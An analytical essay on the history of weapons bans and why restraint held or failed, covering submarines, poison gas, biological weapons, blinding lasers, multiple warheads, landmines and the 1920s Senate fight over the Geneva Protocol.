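At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia proposed a ban on submarines. Many delegates thought submarines would only be useful for defending coasts, yet they voted the proposal down. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that states readily give up weapons they consider unimportant. The likely explanation is that a weapon's value differs from one state to another. Delegates expected submarines to help mainly smaller countries that could not afford large navies, and a weapon that seemed minor to a great naval power could be the best one a small country could buy. When Britain, an island that depended on its merchant shipping, proposed a ban in 1921–22, France and others refused.

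States instead tried to make submarines follow the old rules for surface ships. A warship could attack another warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to warn it, let it surrender, and see its crew to safety. Obeying these rules meant giving up most of what made submarines useful, because a submarine lost its only protection when it surfaced to give a warning, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew.

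Early in the First World War, Germany obeyed the rule against sinking merchant ships without warning. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. The government told Parliament and Washington that the guns were purely defensive, while telling captains to fire on any submarine obviously pursuing them with hostile intent. In February 1915, in answer to a British blockade, Germany declared that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany accepted and Britain refused. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests brought a lull in the attacks, but Germany lifted all restrictions in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate.

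Governments wrote the same rules into treaties in 1930 and 1936. When the next war began, Germany again ordered its submarines to comply, and again abandoned the rules within weeks. The United States, which had protested strongly in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

It's hard to say whether military value or a badly designed rule caused this failure. The submarine was valuable because it could attack unseen, which also made the rule unworkable. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that an agreement to attack only warships might have been possible, though they doubt it would have been as clear as a complete ban. A warships-only agreement would also have protected the merchant ships Britain depended on, so Germany would have had little reason to sign it.

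The bombing of cities should have been easier to stop. Scharre and Lamberth judge that it was largely ineffective in both world wars, that everyone hated it, and that Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid it. When war broke out in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany immediately bombed Poland, which could hardly strike back, on the pretext that Warsaw was a defended city. But Britain and Germany refrained from attacking each other's cities for almost a year.

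British and German restraint in bombing cities broke down in stages. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain began to bomb factories, railways and oil plants in Germany, but its aircraft were so inaccurate that they hit surrounding towns. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and the London Blitz followed. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that both governments wanted to maintain restraint but abandoned it through accident, miscalculation and anger.

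That account may understate how much bombers seemed to matter at the time. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force between the wars, had claimed that bombing did 20 times as much damage to morale as to buildings. He apparently had no evidence, but beliefs like his had led Britain to spend heavily on bombers. After France fell in June 1940, bombers were also almost Britain's only means of hitting Germany itself. The government therefore had a strong defence argument, even if the bombing later achieved much less than it hoped.

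### Poison gas

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers, and many others fled, leaving a gap in the line. The Germans did not advance far through it, partly because their men were reluctant to walk into the cloud. Germany argued that the 1899 ban covered only gas delivered by projectiles. Within months the British were also using chlorine, and both sides later fired it from artillery.

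By 1918, the armies of the First World War had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas had killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, with more than 700 shells fired for each death. These figures exclude the much larger number of soldiers whom gas disabled, but they show how effectively masks could prevent deaths. Cities have no comparable protection against atomic bombs. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 25 to 30 many people once expected, so the non-proliferation treaty has done much to limit their spread. But South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and then dismantled them, and it did so as the conflicts on its borders were winding down.

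The contrast between gas and nuclear weapons supports the view that military value matters most to whether a ban succeeds. But value isn't the only difference between them, because poison had been taboo since antiquity and there was no tradition against nuclear weapons when they were invented.

The best evidence that bans on useful weapons can work comes from the Second World War. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. They fought for years and attacked cities directly, but none of them made significant use of gas against the others on the battlefield. The British and Americans thought gas could be useful, though not decisive. The British planned to use it if Germany invaded, and the Americans considered it for their own invasion of Japan. British planners thought ordinary explosives would work better against troops on the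 beaches, and intended the gas for ports the Germans had captured, where the dockworkers would have no masks.

#### Was it only fear of retaliation?

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why countries have refrained from using gas, and those who did use it mostly chose victims who could not respond in kind. Japan used small amounts against China, which had no gas. Germany murdered prisoners with it in the Holocaust. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Bashar al-Assad used it on Syrian civilians. During the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents that were far deadlier than mustard gas and that the Allies lacked. It never used them in battle, by most accounts because its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too.

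Broader research on the laws of war supports the same conclusion. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. According to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, he found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. On this evidence, a country that had given up its poison gas in 1939 would have taken a serious risk.

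But fear of retaliation did not stop Germany from using gas in 1915, when it had every reason to expect that its enemies would reply in kind. Nor did it prevent the bombing of London and Berlin in 1940. Scharre and Lamberth think two other things helped the ban on gas hold in the Second World War. First, generals knew from experience by 1939 that gas would not win the war, so they had little to gain from using it and would face retaliation if they did. Second, the rule was clear. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. A pilot could bomb a city by mistake, but gas warfare was unlikely to start that way because governments kept the stocks under central control.

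Fear of retaliation in kind is also a poorer explanation of restraint today. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons. By 2022 they had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Most members have kept to the treaty even though they no longer have any gas to retaliate with. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, attributes the treaty's strength to robust institutions and an international taboo. A defender of the claim can answer, probably rightly, that powerful states have other ways to punish a gas attack, including precise conventional weapons and, in some cases, nuclear ones. But this means that a state can safely give up a useful weapon, and even let a rival cheat, if something else deters the rival from using it.

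Profit was hardly at stake with gas, because chemical firms mostly make other things and lost little when governments stopped buying it.

Expanding bullets are a better test of whether profit blocks a ban. They flatten inside the body and make a larger wound. Hunters and police forces buy them because they bring down the target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Armies have mostly complied with the 1899 ban on using them in war. The United States, which never joined the ban, has used them for a few purposes such as hostage rescue. Scharre and Lamberth call the ban largely successful, while Trabucco thinks it shows how fragile humanitarian law is when enforcement is weak. Even if Scharre and Lamberth are right, armies have not given up much, because ordinary bullets also disable people and bullets that flatten easily are worse at getting through body armour.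 The makers also kept their civilian customers.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did this in the middle of the Cold War, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would not use lethal ones first, and he kept the American stockpile.

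Part of the reason was that germs looked like a poor weapon. They take days to make anyone ill, they depend on the weather, and they may spread to the attacker's own side. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Officials still thought that germs might work. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could spread them over a very large area. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need germs, and had every reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. On his argument, biological weapons had little military value for the United States, though they might have had a great deal for other countries.

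The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this restraint into a mutual ban. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth note that the Soviet Union signed it while building a second generation of these weapons. The huge, secret programme continued into the 1990s. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

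The first premise of the competitor argument was therefore correct, since the Soviet Union did continue its biological weapons programme. But the cheating seems to have done very little harm to the states that abstained. Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union used these weapons against any of them, and it could not use them to threaten or deter anyone while it denied having them. The known deaths were among Soviet citizens. The United States suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk and said so publicly in 1980, but did not restart its own programme. It still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

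The second premise, that it is worse for only the rival to have the weapon than for both sides to have it, looks doubtful for biological weapons. American biological weapons would have added nothing to the protection that nuclear weapons already gave Americans against Soviet ones. Scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had similarly argued that existing atomic bombs would be enough. In the case of biological weapons, nearly two decades of Soviet cheating tested this argument.

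The test was incomplete because the superpowers never went to war. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme who left for the United States in 1992, said the programme had prepared smallpox for delivery by long-range missiles. In a war, the states that abstained might have faced diseases for which they had too little vaccine. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would have had more to fear. The cheating also did some harm in peacetime. The United States later paid to help dismantle former Soviet facilities, and opponents of a new treaty can now point to a great power that signed a ban and broke it on a vast scale.

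### How far can we trust the pattern?

If a ban holds, people can easily decide afterwards that the weapon was not very useful. The table below sorts some of the cases by how useful the weapons look in hindsight, based on Scharre and Lamberth's descriptions.

| Usefulness in hindsight | Restraint held | Restraint failed |
|---|---|---|
| High | Guns in Japan | Crossbows; submarines |
| Moderate | Gas in the Second World War; expanding bullets | Gas in the First World War |
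| Low | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Bombing of cities |

On this view, a weapon's military value is a poor guide to whether restraint holds, since restraint both held and failed at every level of value. But governments had to decide without hindsight. In 1915 Germany hoped that gas might break the deadlock on the Western Front, and British air officers before 1939 expected bombing to crush the enemy's will to fight. If we sort the cases by what commanders expected, gas in 1915 and bombing both belong in the top row, and restraint failed for every weapon in that row except guns in Japan, where the government had no serious rival. Gas in the Second World War stays in its current row, because by then commanders had a fair idea of what it could do and still made plans to use it.

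The history supports the claim about military value more strongly when weapons are judged by expectations at the time rather than in hindsight. It also suggests that bans on moderately valuable weapons can hold, at least when the rule is clear and states have other ways to defend themselves. Both results are statistically weak because they rest on a handful of cases, and someone who chose others could get a different table.

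The longer list of 44 has a similar weakness, because its failures don't include separate entries for three efforts that Scharre and Lamberth describe: the rules on air warfare that governments drafted in 1923 and never adopted, the naval talks that failed in 1927, and the 31-nation disarmament conference that failed after 1932. Including them would make the record look worse. On the other hand, countries sometimes show restraint without signing a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back in this way from racing to build anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs (which kill people but leave most buildings standing), and historians may have missed other cases.

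The researchers also have nearly enough factors to explain any outcome. They argue that the limits on submarines failed because the rules were complicated, and that the American–Soviet missile treaties succeeded despite complicated rules because only two states had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime. Each explanation is plausible, but if every exception brings in another factor, it is hard to imagine a result that would prove the theory wrong.

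The best remedy is to make predictions before anyone knows the outcome, as two of these scholars did for autonomous weapons. Crootof predicted in 2015 that a complete ban was unlikely to succeed because states would not give up lawful weapons that were uniquely effective. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought states were unlikely to agree on meaningful rules in the near future, but mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. If states resist regulating a weapon both when they know it is useful and when they don't know, the theory predicts that regulation will succeed only for weapons that everyone already agrees they can do without.

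## Why are weapons already in service harder to ban than new ones?

Governments mostly learn how useful a weapon is by putting it into service, and by then it is harder to give up. This helps explain Watts's finding that widely deployed weapons are hard to regulate. A general who loses his minefields, for example, needs more soldiers to hold the same front, or has to shorten it. Instructors, commanders and purchasing officials have built careers on the weapon and know better than anyone how to argue for keeping it. Substitutes and retraining cost money. The rival probably has a stock as well, so a ban now means that both sides must destroy weapons they could earlier have agreed not to acquire, and each has to wonder whether the other has kept some back.

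When the first Trump administration lifted limits on landmines in 2020, Vic Mercado, a senior Pentagon official, said the old restrictions had left American forces with a "critical capability gap". Banning a weapon that no army has built would not create such a gap.

In the trust game, these costs raise how sure a state must be that its rival will go without the weapon. With the same payoffs as before (4 each if neither has the weapon, 2 each if both do, 3 for having it alone and 0 for going without it alone), a state that has not yet armed needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will stay unarmed. Now suppose both already have the weapon, and giving it up costs each of them 0.5 in substitutes and retraining. A state that disarms gets 3.5 if its rival disarms too and −0.5 if the rival doesn't, so it needs to be more than five-sixths sure that the rival will disarm.

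If a state's loss from giving up the weapon is above 1, disarming together is worth less to it than being the only side to keep the weapon, and the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is above 2, neither side wants the ban even when it is certain the other will disarm, although both would have been better off if nobody had built the weapon. The loss shrinks as weapons wear out, because a state that is about to pay for a new generation gives up less by stopping.

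### Blinding lasers, banned early

A strong enough laser can destroy a soldier's retina from far away. By 1995 the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser for use against enemy optical sights, and critics said it would also blind the people looking through them. A Chinese state company was advertising a blinding laser for sale. No army yet depended on such weapons. Sweden and the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s, and in October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted one by consensus. China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States have joined it. Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has "worked remarkably well to date".

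The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but they may still make and keep them. Armies already had thousands of lasers on tanks and aircraft for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and these can also damage eyes. The protocol exempts blindness that is a side effect of such legitimate uses, including attacks on optical equipment. Dazzlers also stayed legal. The negotiators therefore left nearly all the lasers already in service legal, because the ban covered only a type that hardly any army owned.

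The ban on blinding lasers modestly supports the idea that new weapons are easier to ban. These lasers have never been used on a large scale in battle, so nobody knows how much armies gave up. Officers also had a selfish reason to agree to the ban, because a portable laser might have been cheap enough for almost any enemy to buy, and protective goggles block only the wavelengths they are made for.

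### Multiple warheads, left too late

Some missiles carry several nuclear warheads and release them one after another towards different targets. American engineers developed the technique in the 1960s, largely because the Soviet Union was building missile defences around Moscow and extra warheads could overwhelm them. The United States first tested it in flight on 16 August 1968. The American and Soviet governments were about to announce talks on limiting strategic weapons, known as SALT, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia within days and the talks did not open until November 1969.

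American tests of multiple-warhead missiles were well advanced by April 1970, when the American and Soviet governments each proposed a ban that suited them. The Americans wanted to forbid testing and deployment, which would have preserved their lead, and they demanded inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviets wanted to forbid production and deployment but allow tests, so that their engineers could catch up. Neither accepted the other's plan. The first American missiles with three warheads entered service that June. The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

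Before August 1968, a ban on flight tests of multiple-warhead missiles would have been fairly easy to check, because each country could watch the other's tests from outside, and no general would rely on a missile that had never flown. Once the tests had succeeded, watching for them was much less useful, and satellites could be used to count missile silos but not the warheads inside.

The weapon also lost its original purpose when the two governments signed a treaty, on the same day as SALT I, that limited each side's missile defences to two small sites. The United States kept its multiple warheads anyway because its planners had found them a cheap way to hit more targets. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and put them on larger missiles, which could carry more. American officials then spent years worrying that a Soviet first strike could destroy their silos. One incoming warhead can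 destroy a missile that holds several, so the side that fires first has an advantage. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with such missiles would be like.

Bad timing only partly explains the failure to ban missiles with multiple warheads. American commanders valued their lead, and a president who badly wanted a ban could have halted the tests in 1969, before any of the missiles were in service. Deployment could also be reversed. A 1993 treaty would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, and although it never came into force, the United States had cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014. It could do this partly because its submarines still carried missiles with several warheads.

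### Landmines and the Korean exception

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on them or comes too close. Most armies had used them for decades when campaigners set out to ban them in the 1990s, so the mine treaty is a hard test of whether states can outlaw an established weapon.

In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only on tighter rules for using mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then went outside the CCW and invited every government that would accept a complete ban to return to Ottawa to sign one by the end of 1997. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*, governments adopted the text in Oslo and signed it in Ottawa in 1997, and it came into force on 1 March 1999. Russia and China, which have large stocks of mines and long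 land borders, never joined.

The United States took part in the talks and asked for two exceptions. It wanted a nine-year delay, mainly for South Korea's defence, and permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that it scattered among antitank mines to stop soldiers from clearing them. The other governments refused because an exception for one army would have led others to ask for their own, and President Clinton did not sign the treaty.

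The argument for keeping mines in Korea was that they would slow a North Korean invasion in the first days, before reinforcements could arrive. North Korea had an army of about a million, much of it near the border, and Seoul is only some 30 miles away. This argument rests on the mines' military value, so it would hold even if North Korea had no mines. But in April 1996 a group of retired American commanders published a letter to Clinton calling a ban militarily responsible. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, and James Hollingsworth, who had commanded troops in Korea. The mines in the border zone now belong to South Korea, which has not joined the treaty either, so an American signature would not by itself remove them. But in a war an American general would command South Korean troops alongside his own, and if the United States had joined the treaty,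 it would be awkward for him to order them to lay more mines.

American policy has changed with almost every president since. Clinton set a goal of joining the treaty banning antipersonnel mines in 2006, but George W. Bush dropped it in 2004, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. In 2014 Barack Obama ruled out using the mines anywhere except Korea. Donald Trump cancelled that limit in 2020, and the White House said it could put troops "at a severe disadvantage". Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. The United States then had about 3 million of the mines but had used none since 1991, except in a single incident in Afghanistan around 2002, according to TRT World's *White House announces US to limit use of anti-personnel landmines*. In late 2024 Biden made an exception to his policy and agreed to send some to Ukraine.

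In a memorandum of 2 December 2025 from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy on mines. He ordered a review within 90 days and issued the current interim rules, which apply until he signs a permanent policy. They set no geographic limits and let regional commanders approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup feature that disables them if that fails. The services may scrap only mines that no longer work or are unsafe. Hegseth wrote that mines channel and delay an attacker with fewer soldiers and less ammunition, reasons that had little to do with what rivals own.

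The Korean exception has thus become a general permission. Nobody has confirmed that American forces have used it to lay antipersonnel mines. In 2026, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines cited evidence that American aircraft may have scattered mines in Iran that March. But Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes the campaign's report identifying them as antivehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not cover. The White House would not comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

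The treaty still shows that states can give up an established weapon. By November 2026, 94 of its 162 parties had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). It is harder to show that states gave up a weapon they thought they needed, because many governments with a powerful army across the border never joined. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states did join, but in calmer years before the threat returned.

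### Why five states left

The United Nations keeps the official records of the mine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and it circulated each government's notice of withdrawal with its dates.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
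| Finland | Mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments that left the mine treaty cited a worse security situation, and all but Finland named Russia. Their other reasons differed. Poland's government made almost exactly the competitor argument when it wrote, in the notice printed in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), that enemies might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

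The others mostly described how mines would help them. Lithuania's government expected mines to slow an invasion, strengthen its other barriers and wear down enemy troops, according to the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It also pointed out that treaty membership had not kept Ukraine free of Russian mines. Latvia argued that mines used with other weapons added something no alternative could replace, according to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025). Finland wanted to be ready for long, large-scale warfare, according to the United Nations' *Finland* (2025). Estonia was the most tentative. In a note reproduced in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), it called it an assumption that mines could do much to hold back an invader.

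A minefield slows enemy infantry whether or not the enemy has mines. Most of Lithuania's formal case would therefore remain valid even if Russia joined the treaty and complied with it, though the parliamentary speaker's argument would not. A good substitute for mines or a less threatening neighbour would weaken the formal case.

The withdrawals also don't fit well with the usual account of why deployed weapons survive. Latvia had destroyed the last of its stock in 2010, and Poland and Finland had also got rid of theirs. None of the five countries had minefields in its war plans or an office whose budget depended on mines. Destroying a stock removes the weapon and some of the people who would defend it, but not the knowledge of how it works. The five governments knew what mines could do because they had watched Russia use them in Ukraine, and mines are simple enough to make again. Poland intends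 to acquire almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

The treaty's exit clause may have sped up the withdrawals. Withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end must stay in until the war is over. This keeps a country from dropping the ban when it most wants to use mines, but it also means that a government that fears an attack has to leave early. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other parties rejected this in December because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine has continued to make and use mines.

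#### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had never made, held or used cluster munitions, and it was one of the first states to sign the convention against them. Its government explained in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) that it had hoped the rest of the region would follow its example. Well over a decade later, Estonia, Latvia, Finland, Poland and Russia had all stayed out, and Russia had used the weapons widely in Ukraine. Lithuania tested Oppenheimer and Conant's hope that restraint would set an example, which Truman never did, but a small country's example may carry less weight than a great power's would have.

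Some of the small bombs in a cluster munition fail to explode at first and kill civilians later. In the same notice, Lithuania's government argued that newer models with self-destruct devices had reduced this danger. The convention's drafters had partly foreseen such improvements, and exempted weapons with fewer than ten bombs if each bomb is heavy enough, can find a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Lithuania could have bought those weapons without leaving the convention, so its argument supports leaving only for the sake of weapons that fall short of the exemption.

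The United States, which never joined the convention, has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009. But Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) cites press reports that the Pentagon has agreed to buy at least $210 million worth of new cluster shells from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer.

### Why governments also resist early bans

Governments may refuse to ban a weapon even before it enters service, because they don't yet know what they would be giving up. At The Hague in 1899 an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected to a permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons. He accepted that nobody could steer a balloon well enough to spare civilians, but he thought that later aircraft might strike accurately at the decisive point of a battle and so shorten wars. The delegates limited the ban to five years. When it came up for renewal in 1907, aeroplanes had begun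 to fly, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign.

Crozier was too optimistic about accuracy, at least through the two world wars. But his caution was reasonable given what anyone could know in 1899, and a modern government can make much the same argument about almost any new technology.

People who draft a ban before a weapon is in service also have to guess what form it will take. The delegates who banned gas projectiles in 1899 did not think of soldiers opening canisters upwind of the enemy. The 1995 negotiators did better with blinding lasers because they defined the banned weapon by what it was designed to do rather than by the device used. But a manufacturer can try to avoid that ban by describing a blinding laser as a tool for jamming sensors.

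The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to control, but nobody can see clearly why control would be needed. By the time the harm is plain, people depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

A ban with an expiry date, like the one on balloons, limits the harm from a wrong guess, but it may lapse just as the weapon begins to work. Governments can also act between the first convincing demonstration of a weapon and the first large orders, when they know something about it but do not yet rely on it. Blinding lasers were at that stage in 1995, and autonomous weapons, some of which are now entering service, may already be leaving it. Missiles with multiple warheads went from first flight test to service in only 22 months, and Washington and Moscow were not holding talks for 15 of those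 months.

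## How do profits and defence institutions affect the outcome?

A weapon already in service has supporters in the defence ministry and usually a manufacturer that wants to keep selling it. Ministers and legislators decide whether to accept a treaty banning it, but a few people with a lot to lose can sometimes prevail over a public that dislikes the weapon.

### How a private interest becomes a public one

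The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a ban would remove a risk that 100 million people would each pay $1 to avoid, and would cost five firms $10 million each. The ban is worth having, because its benefits total $100 million and its costs $50 million. But few citizens will spend a day writing to a senator to save a dollar, especially when they will gain from the ban whether or not they helped to win it. Each firm has $10 million at stake, and five firms can agree to share the expense of a campaign more easily than 100 million people can. The firms are therefore much more likely than the public to hire a lobbyist.

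A military service that specialises in a single weapon is in much the same position as the firms. Its officers earn no profit from the weapon, but under a ban they could lose their budget, their posts and the value of their training.

Few legislators will keep a cruel weapon legal to protect a firm's sales, but many more will do so to protect the country. Firms therefore have a stronger public case when they argue from national defence. Outsiders find this argument hard to check, because the people who know most about a weapon are those who make it or train with it. Legislators also risk more by voting for a ban than against one. They may be blamed if war comes and the country lacks the weapon, but they will probably face little criticism for rejecting a good ban.

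The sociologist C. Wright Mills described an alliance of corporations, government and armed forces in *The Power Elite* (1956), and President Eisenhower popularised the term "military-industrial complex" in his farewell address of 1961. According to the historian Faith (2010), in *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government*, Mills thought this alliance threatened constitutional democracy, whereas Eisenhower saw a visible problem that better policy could largely solve. Eisenhower warned against its influence "whether sought or unsought", and that influence can arise without a conspiracy, because firms tend to offer what they know how to build and officers to ask for more of what they know how to use.

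The theory also bears on whether new weapons are easier to ban. Nobody in a ministry depends on a weapon that isn't yet in service, but investors may. Private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, with large sums going to AI and autonomous drones, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House paper on AI competition. Investors who fund a weapon before any army has ordered it have a strong interest in keeping it legal.

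### Poison gas in the United States Senate

In March 1922, only seven weeks after the treaty was signed, the Senate approved a ban on gas warfare with no votes against. American diplomats had proposed the ban at the Washington naval conference, as part of a treaty that also dealt with submarines. Bunn, a former general counsel of the American arms control agency, recounts in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (1969) how Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes sought support for the ban. Hughes had the president appoint an advisory committee of prominent citizens and tried to rally public opinion. The treaty never came into force, because France objected to its rules on submarines.

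Three years later, at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, the American delegation proposed banning gas exports. Other delegates objected that this would penalise countries that could not make their own. The conference settled on a protocol against using gas in war, in almost the same words as the 1922 treaty, and added germ warfare at Poland's suggestion. The United States signed it on 17 June 1925, and President Coolidge sent it to the Senate the following January.

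By then the opponents were well organised. The Chemical Warfare Service, the army branch that made poison gas and trained soldiers to survive gas attacks, had feared abolition since the end of the war. In September 1919 its leader, Amos Fries, gathered a small group of former gas officers to run a publicity campaign. Faith reports that one of them set up a veterans' association to lobby Congress and another used his connections in the chemical industry.

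Supporters of chemical weapons argued that gas was humane. Army hospitals had recorded 70,552 American gas casualties, of whom 1,221, or less than 2 percent, died. But those figures left out men who died before reaching a hospital. German prisoners had told British interrogators that in some cases at least a quarter of the soldiers who breathed gas had died. Fries had reason to know this, because his name is on a summary of the British reports.

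The Service also looked for peacetime uses for its products. It had some success with insecticides and tear gas, but none with scattering crows or keeping barnacles off boats. Two of its doctors thought chlorine could cure colds, so in May 1924 the Service sealed Coolidge in a chamber with a low dose of the gas for 45 minutes. It gave the same treatment to 23 senators and 146 members of the House. Researchers at the University of Minnesota then found that patients who had breathed chlorine recovered at the same speed as patients who had not.

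Not all of this publicity helped the Service. To show that the country needed it, Fries had to stress how dangerous gas was, and the online history *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service* concludes that this increased public demand for regulation.

Chemical firms had their own reasons to help him. During the war they had built up an American dye industry, partly on German patents the government had seized, and they wanted tariffs to keep German dyes out. They told Congress that dye works could switch to making gas and explosives in wartime, so protecting them was a matter of national defence. Congress raised the tariff in 1922. A ban on gas would have weakened one of the industry's best arguments for keeping the tariff.

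At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had served in the wartime gas service. The society lobbied every senator and argued that "all history shows that any effective weapon available will be used". This is a broad form of the competitor argument, because it treats the use of gas as certain whatever anyone signs. The American Legion, a large veterans' organisation, also opposed the protocol. Its legislative committee called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare", according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*. The Legion's members may not have agreed, as one speaker who favoured the protocol claimed he could get 90 percent of any local branch to vote for it.

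The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the Geneva Protocol in June 1926, but the full Senate did not debate it until December. James Wadsworth, who chaired the Military Affairs Committee, led the opposition. He argued that governments would abandon the protocol in wartime, and that no nation could be expected to give up a weapon that might save it. David Reed of Pennsylvania thought gas would be a merciful way to fight a weaker enemy, and gave the example of a war in Central America. Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana supported the industrial chemists and hoped the protocol would never come back to the Senate.

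William Borah, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, spoke for the treaty but had little support. He quoted General Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France and wanted gas abolished. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so opponents could block it with just over a third. Borah withdrew the treaty without a vote. Bunn thinks he did so because he could not get two-thirds.

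Lobbying was only one cause. Hughes's successor, Frank Kellogg, made much less effort, and no senator had been on the delegation to Geneva. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who was urging ratification when he wrote *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969), found that the treaty's supporters had done almost nothing to prepare their case. They seem to have assumed that the Senate would act as it had in 1922. The White House did not enlist the War and Navy departments, although both leaned towards the treaty.

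As a result, the Senate heard the defence case mainly from a small branch of the army and its supporters. In the late 1920s the Chemical Warfare Service had a budget of only about $1.2 million a year. Many other officers doubted that gas was worth much, and Peyton March, the army's chief of staff at the end of the war, called gas warfare cruel and savage in his memoirs.

#### Ratification in 1975

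President Truman withdrew the protocol from the Senate in 1947 along with other dormant treaties. President Nixon sent it back in August 1970, while American troops in Vietnam were using tear gas and herbicides. His administration held that the protocol covered neither. The Foreign Relations Committee disliked this reading and put the treaty aside.

The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* describes the compromise that the Ford administration offered on 10 December 1974. The administration kept its reading of the law but promised, as a matter of policy, not to use herbicides or tear gas first in war, with some exceptions. For example, troops could still use herbicides to clear vegetation around their bases, and tear gas to control rioting prisoners or rescue airmen. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously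 six days later, and Ford ratified it on 22 January 1975. Like Britain and France before it, the United States reserved the right to use gas in response to a gas attack.

The chemical industry later dropped its opposition and supported a ban on chemical weapons. Protests over Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, had damaged its reputation, and in 1990 American firms refused to sell the army an ingredient for nerve gas. Their trade association helped negotiators work out the Chemical Weapons Convention and then urged the Senate to ratify it. Ratification would also protect the firms' exports, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that do not join.

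### Privateering

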